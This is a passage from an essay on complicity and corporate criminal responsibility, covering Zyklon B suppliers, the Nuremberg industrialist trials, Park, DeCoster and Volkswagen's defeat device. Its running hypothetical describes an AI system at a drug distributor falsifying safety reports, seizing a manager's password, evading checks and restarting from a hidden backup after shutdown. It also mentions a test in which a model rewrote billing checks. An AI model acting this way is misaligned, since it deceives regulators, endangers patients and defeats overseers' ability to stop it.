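After the verdict, Tesch's counsel asked for a lighter sentence. He cited pressure from the SS, a plea that German industrialists made at greater length at Nuremberg, and also argued that the SS would have achieved its aims without Tesch. If that was true, Tesch's help may have made no difference to the number of deaths. Christopher Kutz and John Gardner disagree about cases of this kind.

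*Individual Complicity in Collective Wrongdoing* (Lawson, 2011) describes three people who plan to stab a man to death. Each of them wounds him, and any two of the wounds would have killed him, so he would have died even without any one attacker's blow. Yet it seems absurd to conclude that none of them is responsible for his death.

Kutz avoids this result with the idea of a participatory intention, an intention to do one's part in something a group does together. Under his Complicity Principle, as Lawson quotes it, "I am accountable for what others do when I intentionally participate" in their wrong, whatever difference I make. Kutz applies this to the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945. So many airmen took part that no single one made a noticeable difference, but Kutz holds each accountable for the raid because each meant to do his part in it.

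Kutz's principle fits the bomber crews better than Tesch. It requires the participants' goals to overlap, and a person who sells gas for money need not regard the customer's killing as a joint project. Lawson therefore widens the principle to cover anyone who knowingly participates in a collective harm. Lepora and Goodin also think a knowing contribution is enough, even if the accomplice does not join the wrongdoer in a common action.

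Gardner maintains in *Complicity and causality* that accomplices always make a difference, through what the principal does. He considers an arms dealer who says, "If I don't do it, somebody else will." The dealer makes sales of his own and prevents his competitors from making similar ones. Gardner denies that the prevented sales simply cancel out the actual ones, because the dealer has to answer for his own. The dealer could appeal to the prevented sales only if he had entered the trade to prevent them. Tesch's plea fails for the same reason, since nobody suggested that he sold gas to the SS to keep a worse supplier out.

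Kutz replies that Gardner counts differences that have nothing to do with causing a crime. If someone lends a murderer a red shirt to replace a green one, the murder is committed in a red shirt, but the lender has not helped to cause it. A lookout who never has to shout may make no difference to a burglary, yet Kutz thinks the lookout is plainly an accomplice.

This dispute is partly about what counts as a cause. According to *Co-responsibility and Causal Involvement*, Kutz moves too quickly from the claim that a harm did not depend on one person's act to the claim that the act did not help to cause it. If two bullets hit a man at once and either alone would have killed him, it is natural to say that both gunmen caused his death. The same could be said of Lawson's attackers, though less convincingly of the silent lookout.

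A later Zyklon B case shows how requiring proof of a causal contribution can lead to an acquittal. By May 1955, six German courts had found Gerhard Peters, who had run Degesch, to be an accessory to the murder of at least 300,000 people, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Prosecutor Asks Acquittal of Nazi Who Supplied Gas to Kill Jews* (1955). In the trial that followed, the judge acquitted him because there was no "conclusive proof" that the SS had used his deliveries to Auschwitz in the gas chambers. The agency's *Supplier of Cyanide Used in Killing Jews at Auschwitz Acquitted* adds that the judge would not convict Peters of being an accessory to attempted murder.

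If Peters knew what the gas was for, it is hard to believe that his guilt depends on which tins the SS used. Lepora and Goodin's position handles the case better than Kutz's or Gardner's. They require a contribution that was at least potentially causal, so delivering poison to people who are using such poison for murder is enough, even if no one can trace the poison. They also do not require Peters to have joined in the murderers' project.

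### Twitter v. Taamneh and general services

If companies were complicit whenever they might have contributed to a wrong they knew about only vaguely, almost every large supplier would be complicit in something. The US Supreme Court faced this problem in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). An Islamic State gunman killed 39 people in an Istanbul nightclub on New Year's Day 2017. The family of one victim, Nawras Alassaf, sued Twitter, Google and Facebook under a statute that allows claims against those who knowingly give substantial assistance to an act of terrorism. They argued that the companies had known for years that the group used their platforms to recruit and raise money, but had done too little to remove it.

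The Court unanimously rejected the claim. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that the companies had dealt with Islamic State at arm's length, much as they treated other users, and that their algorithms matched content to users regardless of what it was. The family had alleged no meaningful connection between these services and the nightclub attack. They mainly complained that the companies had failed to stop the group from using the services, and the Court found no duty that would make this failure count as assistance.

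In the Court's view, knowledge and assistance can partly make up for each other. Someone who gives a little help may be liable if there is strong evidence that they wished to aid the wrong, while weaker evidence may be enough if they helped a great deal. The Court drew on *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983), in which a woman was liable for a killing that the man she had lived with committed during a burglary. She had not known of any plan to kill, but she had helped with his criminal business for years, including by keeping the accounts for his stolen goods.

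Tesch & Stabenow also sold a product with many lawful customers, but the court found that Tesch and Weinbacher knew which customer was misusing it and for what purpose, and kept arranging deliveries to that customer. Thomas left room for liability in cases like this, noting that the outcome might differ if a supplier provided routine services in an unusual way or sold especially dangerous goods. He cited *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), in which a mail-order drug company had sent a country doctor far more morphine than any ordinary practice could use.

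The comparison has limits, because *Taamneh* was a claim for damages under a particular statute and Tesch faced the death penalty. In both cases, though, it mattered how specific the supplier's knowledge was.

### The technician, before and after reading the logs

Before reading the logs, the technician at the drug distributor is in some ways like the companies in *Taamneh*. The technician provides the AI system with a routine service and has no reason to think it is rewriting safety reports. In Lepora and Goodin's terms, R is zero and the technician is not to blame, even though C may be large, since the system could not alter a report without access to the files.

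That changes if checking the logs is part of the job. A technician who has skipped the weekly check for three months could and should have known about the altered reports, and bears some blame on Lepora and Goodin's account. Under a charge like the one in Hamburg, which required actual knowledge, the same technician would go free. (A technician who suspects something and avoids the logs for that reason is closer to wilful blindness.)

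Suppose the technician now reads the logs and sees the system deleting the patients' collapses from a report to the regulator. The work is the same, so C has not changed, but R has risen sharply because the technician now knows which system is doing wrong, how it is doing it and who will suffer. If a password change then locks the system out of the pharmacists' letters and the system asks the technician to restore access, doing so is no longer routine maintenance in any morally relevant sense.

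Drosihn's acquittal does not help the technician much. Stirling argued that Drosihn could not affect the supply of gas, but the technician can cut off the system's access, at least for a while.

The technician probably doesn't want the reports falsified and may not think of the work as part of any joint plan with the system. Under Kutz's principle, the technician might therefore avoid blame. Under Lawson's version, that defense fails because knowing participation is enough. It also fails under Lepora and Goodin's formula, because a person with no shared purpose can still bear blame through the first term. Saying that another technician would restore the access within the hour is no excuse either, unless the first technician stays to make that harder.

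The AI system's lack of guilt matters less here than it would to a prosecutor. Lepora and Goodin tie an accomplice's blame to how bad the wrong is, not to how blameworthy the principal is. In one of their examples, Sam forces Jim to kill a woman by threatening Jim's wife. Jim does the worse thing, but Sam is more to blame because Jim acts under duress. An AI system that cannot understand wrongdoing is a harder case than Jim, since it is debatable whether it commits a wrong or merely causes harm. But the technician can understand that deceiving the regulator is just as dangerous to patients either way.

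Reading the logs does not immediately make the technician complicit. A technician who reads them in the morning, saves a copy and takes it to the director that afternoon has done nothing wrong by leaving the system connected for a few hours. But if the director does nothing and the technician keeps restoring the system's access for months, having complained once, as Drosihn said he had to Tesch, does not excuse the later help.

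## The Krupp, Flick and IG Farben trials: orders and necessity as excuses

Bruno Tesch's counsel mentioned pressure from the SS when asking for a lighter sentence. Other German businessmen made compulsion their main defence in three trials before American military tribunals at Nuremberg in 1947 and 1948. The defendants had run the Flick coal and steel group, the Krupp steel and armaments firm and the chemical company IG Farben. Their plants had used deported civilians, prisoners of war and concentration-camp inmates as forced labour. The defendants argued that the state had set their production quotas, allocated the workers and would have punished anyone who refused.

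All of them faced a charge of using forced labour, and the results differed widely.

| Trial | Judgment | Defendants judged | Convicted on some charge | Acquitted of everything | Convicted over forced labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flick | 22 December 1947 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| IG Farben | 29–30 July 1948 | 23 | 13 | 10 | 5 |
| Krupp | 31 July 1948 | 12 | 11 | 1 | 11 |

The Farben prosecutors had charged a 24th man, but he was too ill to stand trial, according to United States Military Tribunal VI's *Decision and Judgment of the Tribunal, Statement by Judge Hebert, and Sentences* (1948).

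### Orders and threats in the Nuremberg Charter

Under Article 8 of the Allies' 1945 Charter for trying the Nazi leaders, a superior's order did not free a defendant from responsibility, but the judges could treat it as a reason for a lighter sentence. Control Council Law No. 10, which governed the industrialists' trials, contained the same rule.

The judges who tried the Nazi leaders added the qualification that the true test was "whether moral choice was in fact possible", not whether an order existed. This separates the plea of superior orders from the plea of necessity. A soldier whose officer tells him to shoot a prisoner can plead superior orders. If the officer also holds a gun to his head, he can plead necessity as well. He could plead necessity even if the person holding the gun were a stranger with no right to command him.

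### Why necessity cleared four of Flick's men

The prosecutors in the Flick case argued that businessmen could not plead superior orders, because nobody had given them orders of the military kind, and that a plea of duress required a "clear and present danger". The judges found that such a danger had existed. According to the United Nations War Crimes Commission's *Law Reports of Trials of War Criminals* (1949), the judges thought the police state was always ready to punish anything that looked like obstruction. They accepted the plea of necessity from four of the six defendants and added that a court that refused it might seem to be "wreaking vengeance rather than administering justice".

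The plea of necessity failed for Friedrich Flick and his colleague Bernhard Weiss because Weiss, with Flick's approval, had asked for a larger quota of freight cars for one of the group's plants and then helped to obtain a large number of Russian prisoners of war to build the cars. The idea came from the plant's management, not the government. The judges concluded that the two men had acted to keep the plant near full capacity, not out of fear.

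The judges considered the plea separately for each charge. Otto Steinbrinck, one of the four, was still convicted of supporting the SS, because he and Flick had belonged to a circle of businessmen who gave money to its leader, Heinrich Himmler. Flick testified that he saw his membership as a kind of insurance. But there was no evidence that the two men were similarly compelled to stay in the circle. Some members had left and survived, although none was as prominent as Flick or Steinbrinck.

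### IG Farben and the prisoners at Auschwitz

The Farben judges also believed that refusal was dangerous. They thought that if an executive had refused forced workers, the government would have treated him as a saboteur, and they had heard credible evidence that Hitler would have welcomed the chance to make an example of him.

The IG Farben judges then held that a defendant cannot plead necessity if he was himself responsible for the order or its execution, did more than it required, or acted on his own initiative. They relied on the Flick case and on a French tribunal's conviction of the steel magnate Hermann Roechling, who had lobbied Berlin for Belgian workers and Russian teenagers. The French tribunal had acquitted two of his co-defendants because the evidence did not show that they had taken such initiative.

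Farben's own initiative was clearest at Auschwitz, where the company built a plant for synthetic rubber and fuel. United States Military Tribunal VI found that the nearby concentration camp was an important reason for choosing the site, though perhaps not the decisive one, and that the planners meant to use its prisoners from the start. The chief engineer, Walter Duerrfeld, reported that the camp's commandant was very willing to help and would supply about 1,000 unskilled workers in 1941. By that October, 2,700 men were working on the site, 1,300 of them from the camp. The tribunal convicted Duerrfeld and four men senior to him over forced labour and sentenced them to between six and eight years in prison.

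A high position alone was not enough for a conviction. Christian Schneider had the title of chief plant leader for all of IG Farben, but according to Mazal Library's *Nuernberg Military Tribunal, Volume VIII*, he mainly coordinated housing and welfare. The judges acquitted him because they saw too little evidence that he had taken any initiative in procuring or allocating workers.

One of the Farben judges, Paul Hebert, dissented on forced labour and would have convicted 20 of the 23 defendants of it. He accepted that there had been a reign of terror, but said Farben used forced workers because it needed labour, not because of the terror. He quoted a defendant's explanation that "we simply did not have enough workers any longer". He also argued that Control Council Law No. 10 in any case allowed government compulsion to count only as a reason for a lighter sentence.

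### The Krupp judges ask what moved the defendants

A day after the Farben judgment, the Krupp judges reached a conclusion much like Hebert's. According to *The Krupp Trial*, they held that a threat supports a plea of necessity only if it makes someone do what he otherwise would not have done. They judged this by what each defendant honestly believed at the time. The plea failed because the evidence of the firm's "ardent desire to employ forced labour" showed that its managers had wanted the same thing as the state.

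The judges also compared the danger to the defendants with the harm they did. They thought that for refusing forced labour, Alfried Krupp would in all likelihood have lost his plant and the others their posts. One of the defence's own documents supported this, showing that the High Command had dismissed a general for refusing to deport French workers. In a passage printed in Mazal Library's *Nuernberg Military Tribunal, Volume IX*, the judges added that even in a concentration camp, the defendants would have been no worse off than the thousands of people whom the defendants exposed to starvation and air raids every day.

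They also noticed that the defendants contradicted themselves by saying they had not dared to disobey while claiming credit for disobeying. For instance, the defendants claimed that when the Gestapo ordered interference with the pregnancies of women deported from the east, the firm had backed a company doctor who did not want to comply.

The two rules give different results for a manager who faced a real threat but would have used forced labour without it. Under the Farben rule he goes free if he waits for the government to send the workers, but under the Krupp rule he is guilty. The Krupp rule is more convincing, because a threat that made no difference to what someone did can hardly excuse it. It is also harder to apply, because a court has to work out what people would have done in a country without terror. Initiative is useful evidence, since people rarely ask for more of something they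 accept only out of fear. A lack of initiative proves much less, since a manager may simply be content with the workers he receives.

The case of Ewald Loeser, Krupp's finance director until 1943, is harder to judge. He resigned over a disagreement about company policy, and the Gestapo arrested him in 1944. The presiding judge was convinced that he had belonged to the resistance against Hitler all along. The tribunal still convicted him for what he had done at the firm. The judge agreed with the verdict but thought the time Loeser had already spent in prison was punishment enough.

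### Manifestly unlawful orders

The Rome Statute of 1998, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, protects people who obey orders slightly more than the Nuremberg Charter did. Under Article 33, an order from a government or a superior, military or civilian, can relieve someone of responsibility, but only if they were legally obliged to obey, they did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful, so the defence matters mainly for war crimes.

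An order is manifestly unlawful if anyone in the recipient's place would see at once that it was criminal. The best-known description comes from an Israeli military court. In 1956, border policemen shot Arab villagers who were returning to Kafr Qasim after the start of a curfew they had not heard about. The court convicted policemen who had obeyed the order to shoot, and Judge Benjamin Halevy compared the illegality of such an order to a black flag flying above it.

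The clerk at the drug distributor will never be tried under the Rome Statute, but its test is still useful for thinking about orders given in an office. An instruction to file the attached report by five o'clock does not look criminal. The report's contents make filing it a crime, and the clerk may not have the letters that would reveal this. An instruction to first remove every mention of patients collapsing from the report would be different, because anyone could see what is wrong with it without legal training.

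### The employee who obeys a manager

English and American criminal law have no general defence of obeying an employer. The Model Penal Code, an American draft that many states have drawn on, excuses members of the armed forces, but not civilians, who follow orders they do not know to be unlawful.

An instruction can still help an employee indirectly. If a manager tells a driver to collect some crates that turn out to be stolen, the instruction helps explain why the driver thought the job was legitimate. That belief makes the driver innocent, and would do so even if a customer had made the request. A judge may also give a lighter sentence to a junior employee who obeyed than to the manager who planned the crime.

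Fear of dismissal is generally not duress. The Krupp judges quoted the German criminal code of the time, which required a present danger to the life or limb of the defendant or his relatives. English courts today require a threat of death or serious injury. The judges also quoted an American textbook that allowed a plea of necessity only if the evil was serious and irreparable, there was no other adequate way to escape it, and the response was proportionate to the danger. Losing a job can be a serious harm, but most people can eventually find other work. An employee can usually escape the pressure by resigning, and a lost salary rarely outweighs a serious injury to somebody else.

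Accepting the threat of dismissal as an excuse for crimes would also let any employer make its staff immune from prosecution by threatening to sack them.

Fear of losing a job can still reduce a person's moral blame. Someone who files one false report because their child's medical insurance depends on the job is less to blame than someone who files it for a bonus. How much the fear excuses also depends on the harm done. A fear that partly excuses a false expense claim does much less to excuse hiding that patients are collapsing.

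### Reasons to trust a superior

An order can also affect blame by giving the person who receives it a reason to think the act is right. Suppose a newly qualified nurse sees that a consultant has prescribed twice the usual dose of a drug. She would not have chosen that dose, but the consultant has examined the patient, knows more about the drug and will have to answer for any mistake, so she may reasonably conclude that this patient needs it. If the dose does harm, she is much less to blame than if she had chosen it herself.

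In *On Following Orders in an Unjust War* (2007), the philosopher David Estlund argues more boldly that soldiers can have a duty to obey even when the decision to fight was mistaken, if the state made it by an honest procedure that tends to get such questions right. The nurse needs only the weaker claim that her mistake was reasonable.

That claim depends on evidence, so other evidence can defeat it. The nurse cannot rely on the consultant's judgement if he is visibly drunk, or if the dose is fifty times the usual one. The industrialists could not have used this argument. No Farben manager could have supposed that the government knew something he did not that made it right to use the prisoners at Auschwitz.

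An instruction from an AI system can sometimes give a person this kind of reason. The distributor's system has processed every pharmacist's letter, while the clerk may have read none. If the system's reports have been accurate for two years, the clerk has some reason to trust the next one.

But a record like that is weakest as evidence when the clerk most needs it. A system that lies only to protect its sales target will have the same record as an honest one until an accurate report threatens that target. The same is true of a dishonest manager, but a manager risks prison and disgrace for lying to a regulator, and colleagues may have seen how that manager behaves when honesty is against the manager's interests. The system has no career to lose, and the legal risk falls on the owners. Anyone who has heard of tests like the healthcare-billing simulation, in which a model under financial pressure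 rewrote the billing checks, has a further reason for caution.

The clerk also can't easily get a second opinion from the system, whereas the nurse can ask another doctor. If the clerk questions a report and the system explains why it is correct, the explanation comes from the same source as the report, so asking again adds almost nothing. A brief check by a pharmacist who had read the letters would be worth more.

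### Authority given and authority taken

How far the clerk can trust the system also depends on how it came to give orders. The distributor's owners put it in charge, so staff have roughly the same duty to follow its instructions about prices and schedules as to follow a human manager's. The owners' choice is also some evidence that the system is fit for the job, at least if they tested it first.

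The duty does not cover filing a falsified report, because the owners have no right to deceive the regulator and so cannot pass that right on.

Suppose instead that the owners had installed the system only to forecast demand, but it obtained a manager's password, gave itself access to the staff rota and began assigning work. Its instructions would have no more authority than those of a stranger who sat down at the manager's desk. The clerk would have no duty to obey even the harmless ones. Anyone who learned how the system got its position would also have good reason to distrust it.

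The clerk may not be able to tell whether the owners appointed the system, but an excuse based on trust depends on what the clerk had reason to believe. A clerk who reasonably thinks the owners appointed it is no more to blame for filing a report than if they had. After an announcement that the system only forecasts demand, the clerk ought to ask why it is handing out work.

Unlike the plea of superior orders, the plea of necessity does not require the person making the threat to have any authority. A system that had seized control would have no claim to the clerk's obedience, but if it hired someone to threaten the clerk's family, the clerk could still plead duress, because the threat would be as frightening as one from a criminal gang.

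### What the clerk can plead

The clerk's best excuse is that they honestly trusted the system, but that excuse holds only while the trust is reasonable. Once the clerk has seen a pharmacist's letter about a collapse that the report leaves out, the system's instruction no longer gives them much reason to believe the report. Experiments are needed to find out whether people in that position actually stop obeying a machine, but they have little excuse if they carry on without asking anyone.

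Now suppose the clerk asks the director, who says a doctor has reviewed the case and found that the drug did not cause the collapse. This gives the clerk a new reason for trust, from a person who can be held to account. That may be enough for a single unclear case, but not if the letters keep arriving and the reports keep omitting them.

If the clerk knows that the reports are false, the only remaining defence is necessity, and it is weak. The system can end the clerk's contract, and the Krupp judges expected the firm's managers to lose about as much for refusing to use forced labour. The clerk is much poorer and less influential than those managers were, so the loss may hurt more and the clerk may be less to blame. Under the law, the clerk should still refuse to file the reports, which is easier than going to the regulator because the clerk only has to stop taking part.

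Acting on their own initiative would make the clerk's position worse, as it did for Flick and Weiss. For example, if the regulator sends back a report with questions, the clerk might suggest to the system, without being told to, a vaguer phrase that will attract fewer questions. The clerk might also volunteer to file a backlog of altered reports over the weekend for extra pay. The clerk could not excuse either act by pointing to the system's orders or the fear of dismissal.

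## Dotterweich and Park: officers punished for what they could have prevented

The IG Farben judges would not convict a manager for his rank alone. American food and drug law is stricter with managers, although the penalties are far lighter. Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, a court can convict an officer who had the authority to prevent or correct a violation, even if he neither took part in it nor knew about it.

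### A drug wholesaler and a supermarket president

Joseph Dotterweich was president and general manager of the Buffalo Pharmacal Company, which bought drugs from manufacturers, repacked them under its own label and shipped them to other states. Prosecutors charged him and the company under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 with shipping misbranded and adulterated drugs. The jury could not agree about the company but convicted Dotterweich on all three counts. An appeals court reversed his conviction because it thought Congress had meant to punish only the company, unless the company was a sham hiding its owner.

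In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court reinstated the conviction by five votes to four. Justice Felix Frankfurter reasoned that a company can act only through people, and that if the law did not punish those people, an illegal business could treat its fines as a licence fee. He accepted that the Act could punish someone with no awareness of wrongdoing, "otherwise innocent but standing in responsible relation to a public danger". This might be hard on the officer, he reasoned, but an officer at least has the chance to find out what the company is selling, while its customers are helpless.

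Frankfurter refused to define which employees stand in a "responsible relation" to a danger. He thought doing so would be "too treacherous" and left the question to prosecutors, judges and juries. Justice Frank Murphy dissented, arguing that guilt is personal and that there was no evidence Dotterweich had known of the shipments. He added that early drafts of the Act had made officers liable for violations they authorised, ordered or carried out, and that Congress had deleted even this clause.

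The usual test for officers comes from the U.S. Supreme Court in *United States v. Park* (1975). John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees and 874 shops. In April 1970 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to him about rodents in the company's Philadelphia warehouse. In late 1971 FDA inspectors found rat and mouse droppings in the Baltimore warehouse too, and the agency wrote to him again. Park consulted his vice president for legal affairs, who told him the head of the Baltimore division was dealing with it. When the inspectors returned in March 1972, they found that conditions had improved but that rodents had still contaminated some of the food.

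Acme pleaded guilty and Park went to trial. He argued that the president of a large company has to delegate. He said he had given sanitation to "dependable subordinates" and did not believe he could have done anything more constructive than what they were already doing. On cross-examination he admitted that the system "wasn't working perfectly" and that he was responsible for any result in the company. The jury convicted him, and the judge fined him $50 on each of five counts.

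An appeals court ordered a new trial, but the Supreme Court restored the conviction by six votes to three. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that prosecutors must show that the officer's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or promptly correct it, and that he failed to do so. A job title is not enough. An officer who claims that he was "powerless" to prevent or correct the violation must produce some evidence, but the prosecution must still prove beyond reasonable doubt that he had the power.

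Park's lawyers never asked the trial judge to put that question to the jury, and doing so probably would not have saved him. Burger remarked that even if no president could control daily conditions in 874 shops, a president might be able to keep 16 warehouses clean. The 1970 letter also weakened Park's argument about delegation, because almost the same people were in charge of sanitation in both cities. He had therefore been on notice for well over a year that he could not simply rely on them.

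Justice Potter Stewart, dissenting, agreed that the Act allowed a court to convict a negligent officer, but he thought the judge had not told the jury to look for negligence. He paraphrased the judge's instructions as "You must find the defendant guilty if you conclude that he is guilty."

Burger's test would have suited the failed prosecution over the Herald of Free Enterprise, because some of the ferry company's managers had the authority to install warning lights but did not do so.

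### Prison for the owners of an egg company

The Eighth Circuit's decision in *United States v. DeCoster* (2016) concerned Jack DeCoster, who owned the Iowa egg producer Quality Egg, and his son Peter, its chief operating officer. Public health officials estimated that 56,000 Americans fell ill with salmonella in 2010 after eating contaminated eggs, and traced the outbreak to the company. FDA inspectors found live rodents among the hens and, in one building, manure piled to the rafters. Employees had also falsified safety records and bribed a government inspector.

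Both men pleaded guilty as responsible corporate officers. They said they had not known the eggs were contaminated, but accepted that they had the authority to stop the sales if they had known. The trial judge sentenced each of them to three months in prison and a $100,000 fine. C. Arlen Beam, the dissenting appeal judge, pointed out that Dotterweich had received a $500 fine on each count and 60 days' probation, and that Park had paid $250 in all.

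The DeCosters argued that the Constitution forbids courts to imprison people who have done nothing wrong themselves. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported them in its brief in *United States v. DeCoster* (2015), arguing that the Supreme Court had allowed fines under the doctrine but had never approved prison based on strict liability (liability without proof of fault).

The appeal court upheld the sentences by two votes to one. The majority said that the doctrine punishes an officer for his own failure to prevent a violation, not vicariously for a subordinate's act, and that the DeCosters had been negligent. Judge Raymond Gruender joined the decision only because of that negligence, which he read *Park* as requiring. He agreed with Beam, who dissented, that prison for purely vicarious liability would raise serious constitutional concerns. Beam saw no proof of a guilty mind, or perhaps even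 of negligence. He stressed that the government had conceded nobody at the company knew the eggs were contaminated, and that the new federal salmonella rules were not binding before July 2010. According to Katten's *DeCoster Rehearing Denied*, the court later refused to rehear the case.

The majority's reply is convincing for the DeCosters. Tests of their hens and barns in Iowa had been coming back positive for salmonella since 2006, and they had already got rid of it at their farms in Maine by following consultants' advice. They had good reason to suspect the eggs but tested them only once before July 2010. The reply is less convincing for Dotterweich, because Frankfurter's opinion doesn't name anything he should have done differently.

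Sepinwall (2014), in *Responsible Shares and Shared Responsibility*, defends the stricter rule, which applies even to officers who did not culpably fail to prevent the crime. Hasnas (2019), in *The Real Danger of the Responsibility Surplus*, argues that extending the doctrine would probably increase corporate crime and hold back efforts to build healthier company cultures. Although he is not criticising the existing doctrine, his worry about incentives bears on Sepinwall's position too. If careful and careless officers face the same conviction, care protects an officer only by making a violation less likely. Under Gruender's reading, care also gives the officer a defence, which seems fairer and more useful.

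### Why an officer must act when a bystander need not

All this concerns officers who did not know about the crime. Under corporate criminal law, officers who do know that another employee is about to commit a crime must actively intervene, and cannot excuse themselves as bystanders.

Suppose two passengers on a train overhear a warehouse manager on the phone, arranging to ship eggs that he knows are contaminated. One is a stranger and the other is the egg company's finance director. Perhaps the stranger should tell somebody, but staying silent is generally not a crime. The finance director is not free to stay silent, even though she knows no more than the stranger and does not run the warehouse.

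*Moral Entanglement in Group Decision-Making* (2024) attributes the difference to the finance director's membership of the company. It argues that when people join an organised group of this kind, their own moral responsibility becomes entangled with the other members' decisions, whether or not they intend it. On this view, her own company is making the shipment, and she is one of the people through whom it makes decisions.

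A simpler explanation is that she accepted a post that gives her the power to stop the shipment. The two explanations usually lead to the same result, but they can lead to different results if an officer has no real power. A duty based on power alone then disappears, while one based on membership may still require her to protest, refuse to sign papers or resign, because the company goes on acting partly in her name.

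The duty to intervene starts when an officer learns of the crime, whereas *Park* requires officers to look for violations. The argument from membership also gives some support to this requirement, because someone whose moral position depends on what colleagues decide has a good reason to find out what they are deciding.

### A director with a working switch

The invented drug distributor is in much the same trade as Buffalo Pharmacal. Suppose the altered safety reports violate the same Act, the director's switch for the AI system works, and the director has signed the system's documents without seeing a pharmacist's letter.

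Prosecutors would need a guilty principal to convict the clerk as an accomplice, but not to convict the director. The doctrine requires only a violation and an officer who could have prevented it. *Corporate Criminal Law Is Too Broad, Worse, It's Too Narrow* (2021) predicts that machine learning will make it even harder to trace a company's misconduct to a single offender. If so, prosecutors will have more reason to charge officers for what they failed to prevent.

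The director would probably say, as Park did, that the system had been dependable. Its record is some evidence for this, but Burger thought an officer's main duty was to set up measures that prevent violations. A director who had no check at all could not fairly claim to have been careful, but one who paid a pharmacist to compare twenty letters with the reports every month could, even if the system evaded that check.

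A warning would make the director's position much worse. Suppose the regulator writes to ask why a hospital's account of a collapse is missing from the latest report. The director forwards the question to the AI system, which replies that it has corrected a filing error. Park made a similar mistake when he relied on people whose arrangements had already failed in Philadelphia to deal with the Baltimore warehouse, though unlike the director he had several people to ask.

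### A switch that exists only on paper

Liability of this kind makes sense only if the officer can stop the wrong. Suppose the director presses the switch and the system restarts ten minutes later from a backup whose password only the owners have. Burger wrote that the Act does not demand what is "objectively impossible", so the director can claim to have been powerless.

The claim should fail if stopping the system was disruptive but possible. A shutdown that delays deliveries to 300 pharmacies is serious, and the director would need to arrange for someone to take urgent orders by phone, but it is not impossible. If the regulator rejects unsigned reports, the director can also stop them by refusing to sign. Another option is to tell the technician to cut off the system's access.

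A director can also lack the power to prevent wrongdoing even when all the controls work. Suppose the system sends the director 400 documents a day to sign, each with a summary the system wrote. The director could stop any of them but doesn't have time to find out which ones to stop.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people in such positions come to take the blame. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", a human operator with limited control absorbs the blame for an accident, which protects the technology's reputation.

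One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought there was too much water in the system. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water in the steam generator tank, so operators had to infer the level from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Plant managers had also ignored filters that kept clogging. The early headlines nevertheless blamed human error.

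In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France jet over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly the plane. They raised the nose when they should have lowered it, and all 228 people on board died. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but American news reports focused on the pilots. Elish cites research finding that people who mostly monitor a machine lose skill and awareness, so they are poorly prepared to take over in an emergency. An American regulation nevertheless makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, no matter how much of the flying the computer does.

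A director's signature could serve the same purpose for an AI system. The more dependable the system has been, the less attention the director is likely to pay to the report that matters. But Elish writes about public blame rather than legal liability, and her pilots had about four minutes, while the director has months to hire the pharmacist and a court would have time to study the logs. When the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, inquiries had gone on for months before the press reported the accidents, and the blame fell on the computer and its manufacturer.

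### Accepting the post

Even a director who really is powerless may be at fault for having taken the job. Burger justified the demands on officers partly by noting that they "voluntarily assume positions of authority" in businesses that affect public health. A driver who sets out knowing the brakes are faulty can't excuse a crash by saying they failed. Likewise, a director who accepts a large salary to sign whatever the system produces, and never asks whether the switch works, has risked other people's health before the first false report goes out.

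This applies only if the director knew, or could easily have found out, that the post carried no real power. Suppose the owners promote the clerk to director and demonstrate a switch that seems to stop everything, but hide the backup. The clerk has been deceived, and Elish's description fits well. Pressure to accept the promotion would also reduce the clerk's blame. A director who should have asked but didn't is guilty of carelessness, which is less serious than knowing about the collapses and concealing them.

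If powerlessness were always a complete excuse, owners could protect everyone by appointing directors who can't stop anything. Treating careless acceptance of the job as a fault gives candidates a reason to test the switch before they take it. Doing so doesn't clear the owners, since Burger expected that more than one person in a company might be liable. If the owners kept the only password to the backup, they had the power the director lacked, and prosecutors should look at them first.

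## Volkswagen: engineers who cheated to meet a target

Engineers and managers at the German carmaker Volkswagen planned their violation, unlike Joseph Dotterweich and John Park, whom American courts convicted of violations they had not planned. They wanted to sell diesel cars in the United States but could not design one that both met the legal emissions limits and appealed to enough buyers. From 2009 to 2015, the company and its subsidiaries sold about 585,000 diesel cars there with software that cheated the official emissions tests.

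The fullest account of who decided this is in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*, which Volkswagen signed in January 2017. The company accepted the attached statement of facts as true. The managers it describes did not sign the agreement, and prosecutors identified them only by letters, so the statement is better evidence of what the company admits than of what any one manager was thinking.

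### How the cars recognised a test

American regulators test a car's exhaust on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stands still. The driver follows a published schedule of speeds, which software can recognise because it is always the same. When Volkswagen's software detected the test, it ran the emissions controls at full strength, and the car met the limit for nitrogen oxides, a group of gases that damage the lungs. On the road, the software switched to a mode in which the controls did much less, and the car sometimes emitted 35 times the permitted amount. Under American law, such software is a "defeat device". The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) will not certify a car that has one, and no manufacturer may sell a car without a certificate.

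The cars could run cleanly, as they did in every test, but doing so all the time had drawbacks. The smaller engine's exhaust system was not built to run in test mode for long periods. The larger engine, designed by Volkswagen's subsidiary Audi, cleaned its exhaust with a mixture of urea and water. Using enough of it on the road would have required a bigger tank, which meant a smaller boot, and more frequent services.

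The engineers therefore had to satisfy the regulator while keeping the car durable, roomy and cheap to run. A buyer would soon notice a small boot or a broken exhaust but could not measure nitrogen oxides.

### Objections inside the company

Volkswagen's engineers took the idea from Audi. In May 2006, one of them warned colleagues by email that a function in Audi's software was "pure" test-beating and that they could not use it unchanged in the American project. That autumn, lower-level engineers objected to the device, with their supervisors' support, and took the matter to the head of engine development. At a November meeting, he decided to go ahead and told those present, in substance, not to get caught.

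A new head of the department took over in 2007. That October, he led an angry meeting about the technical problems and let the project continue, although he knew the cars could pass the American tests only with the device.

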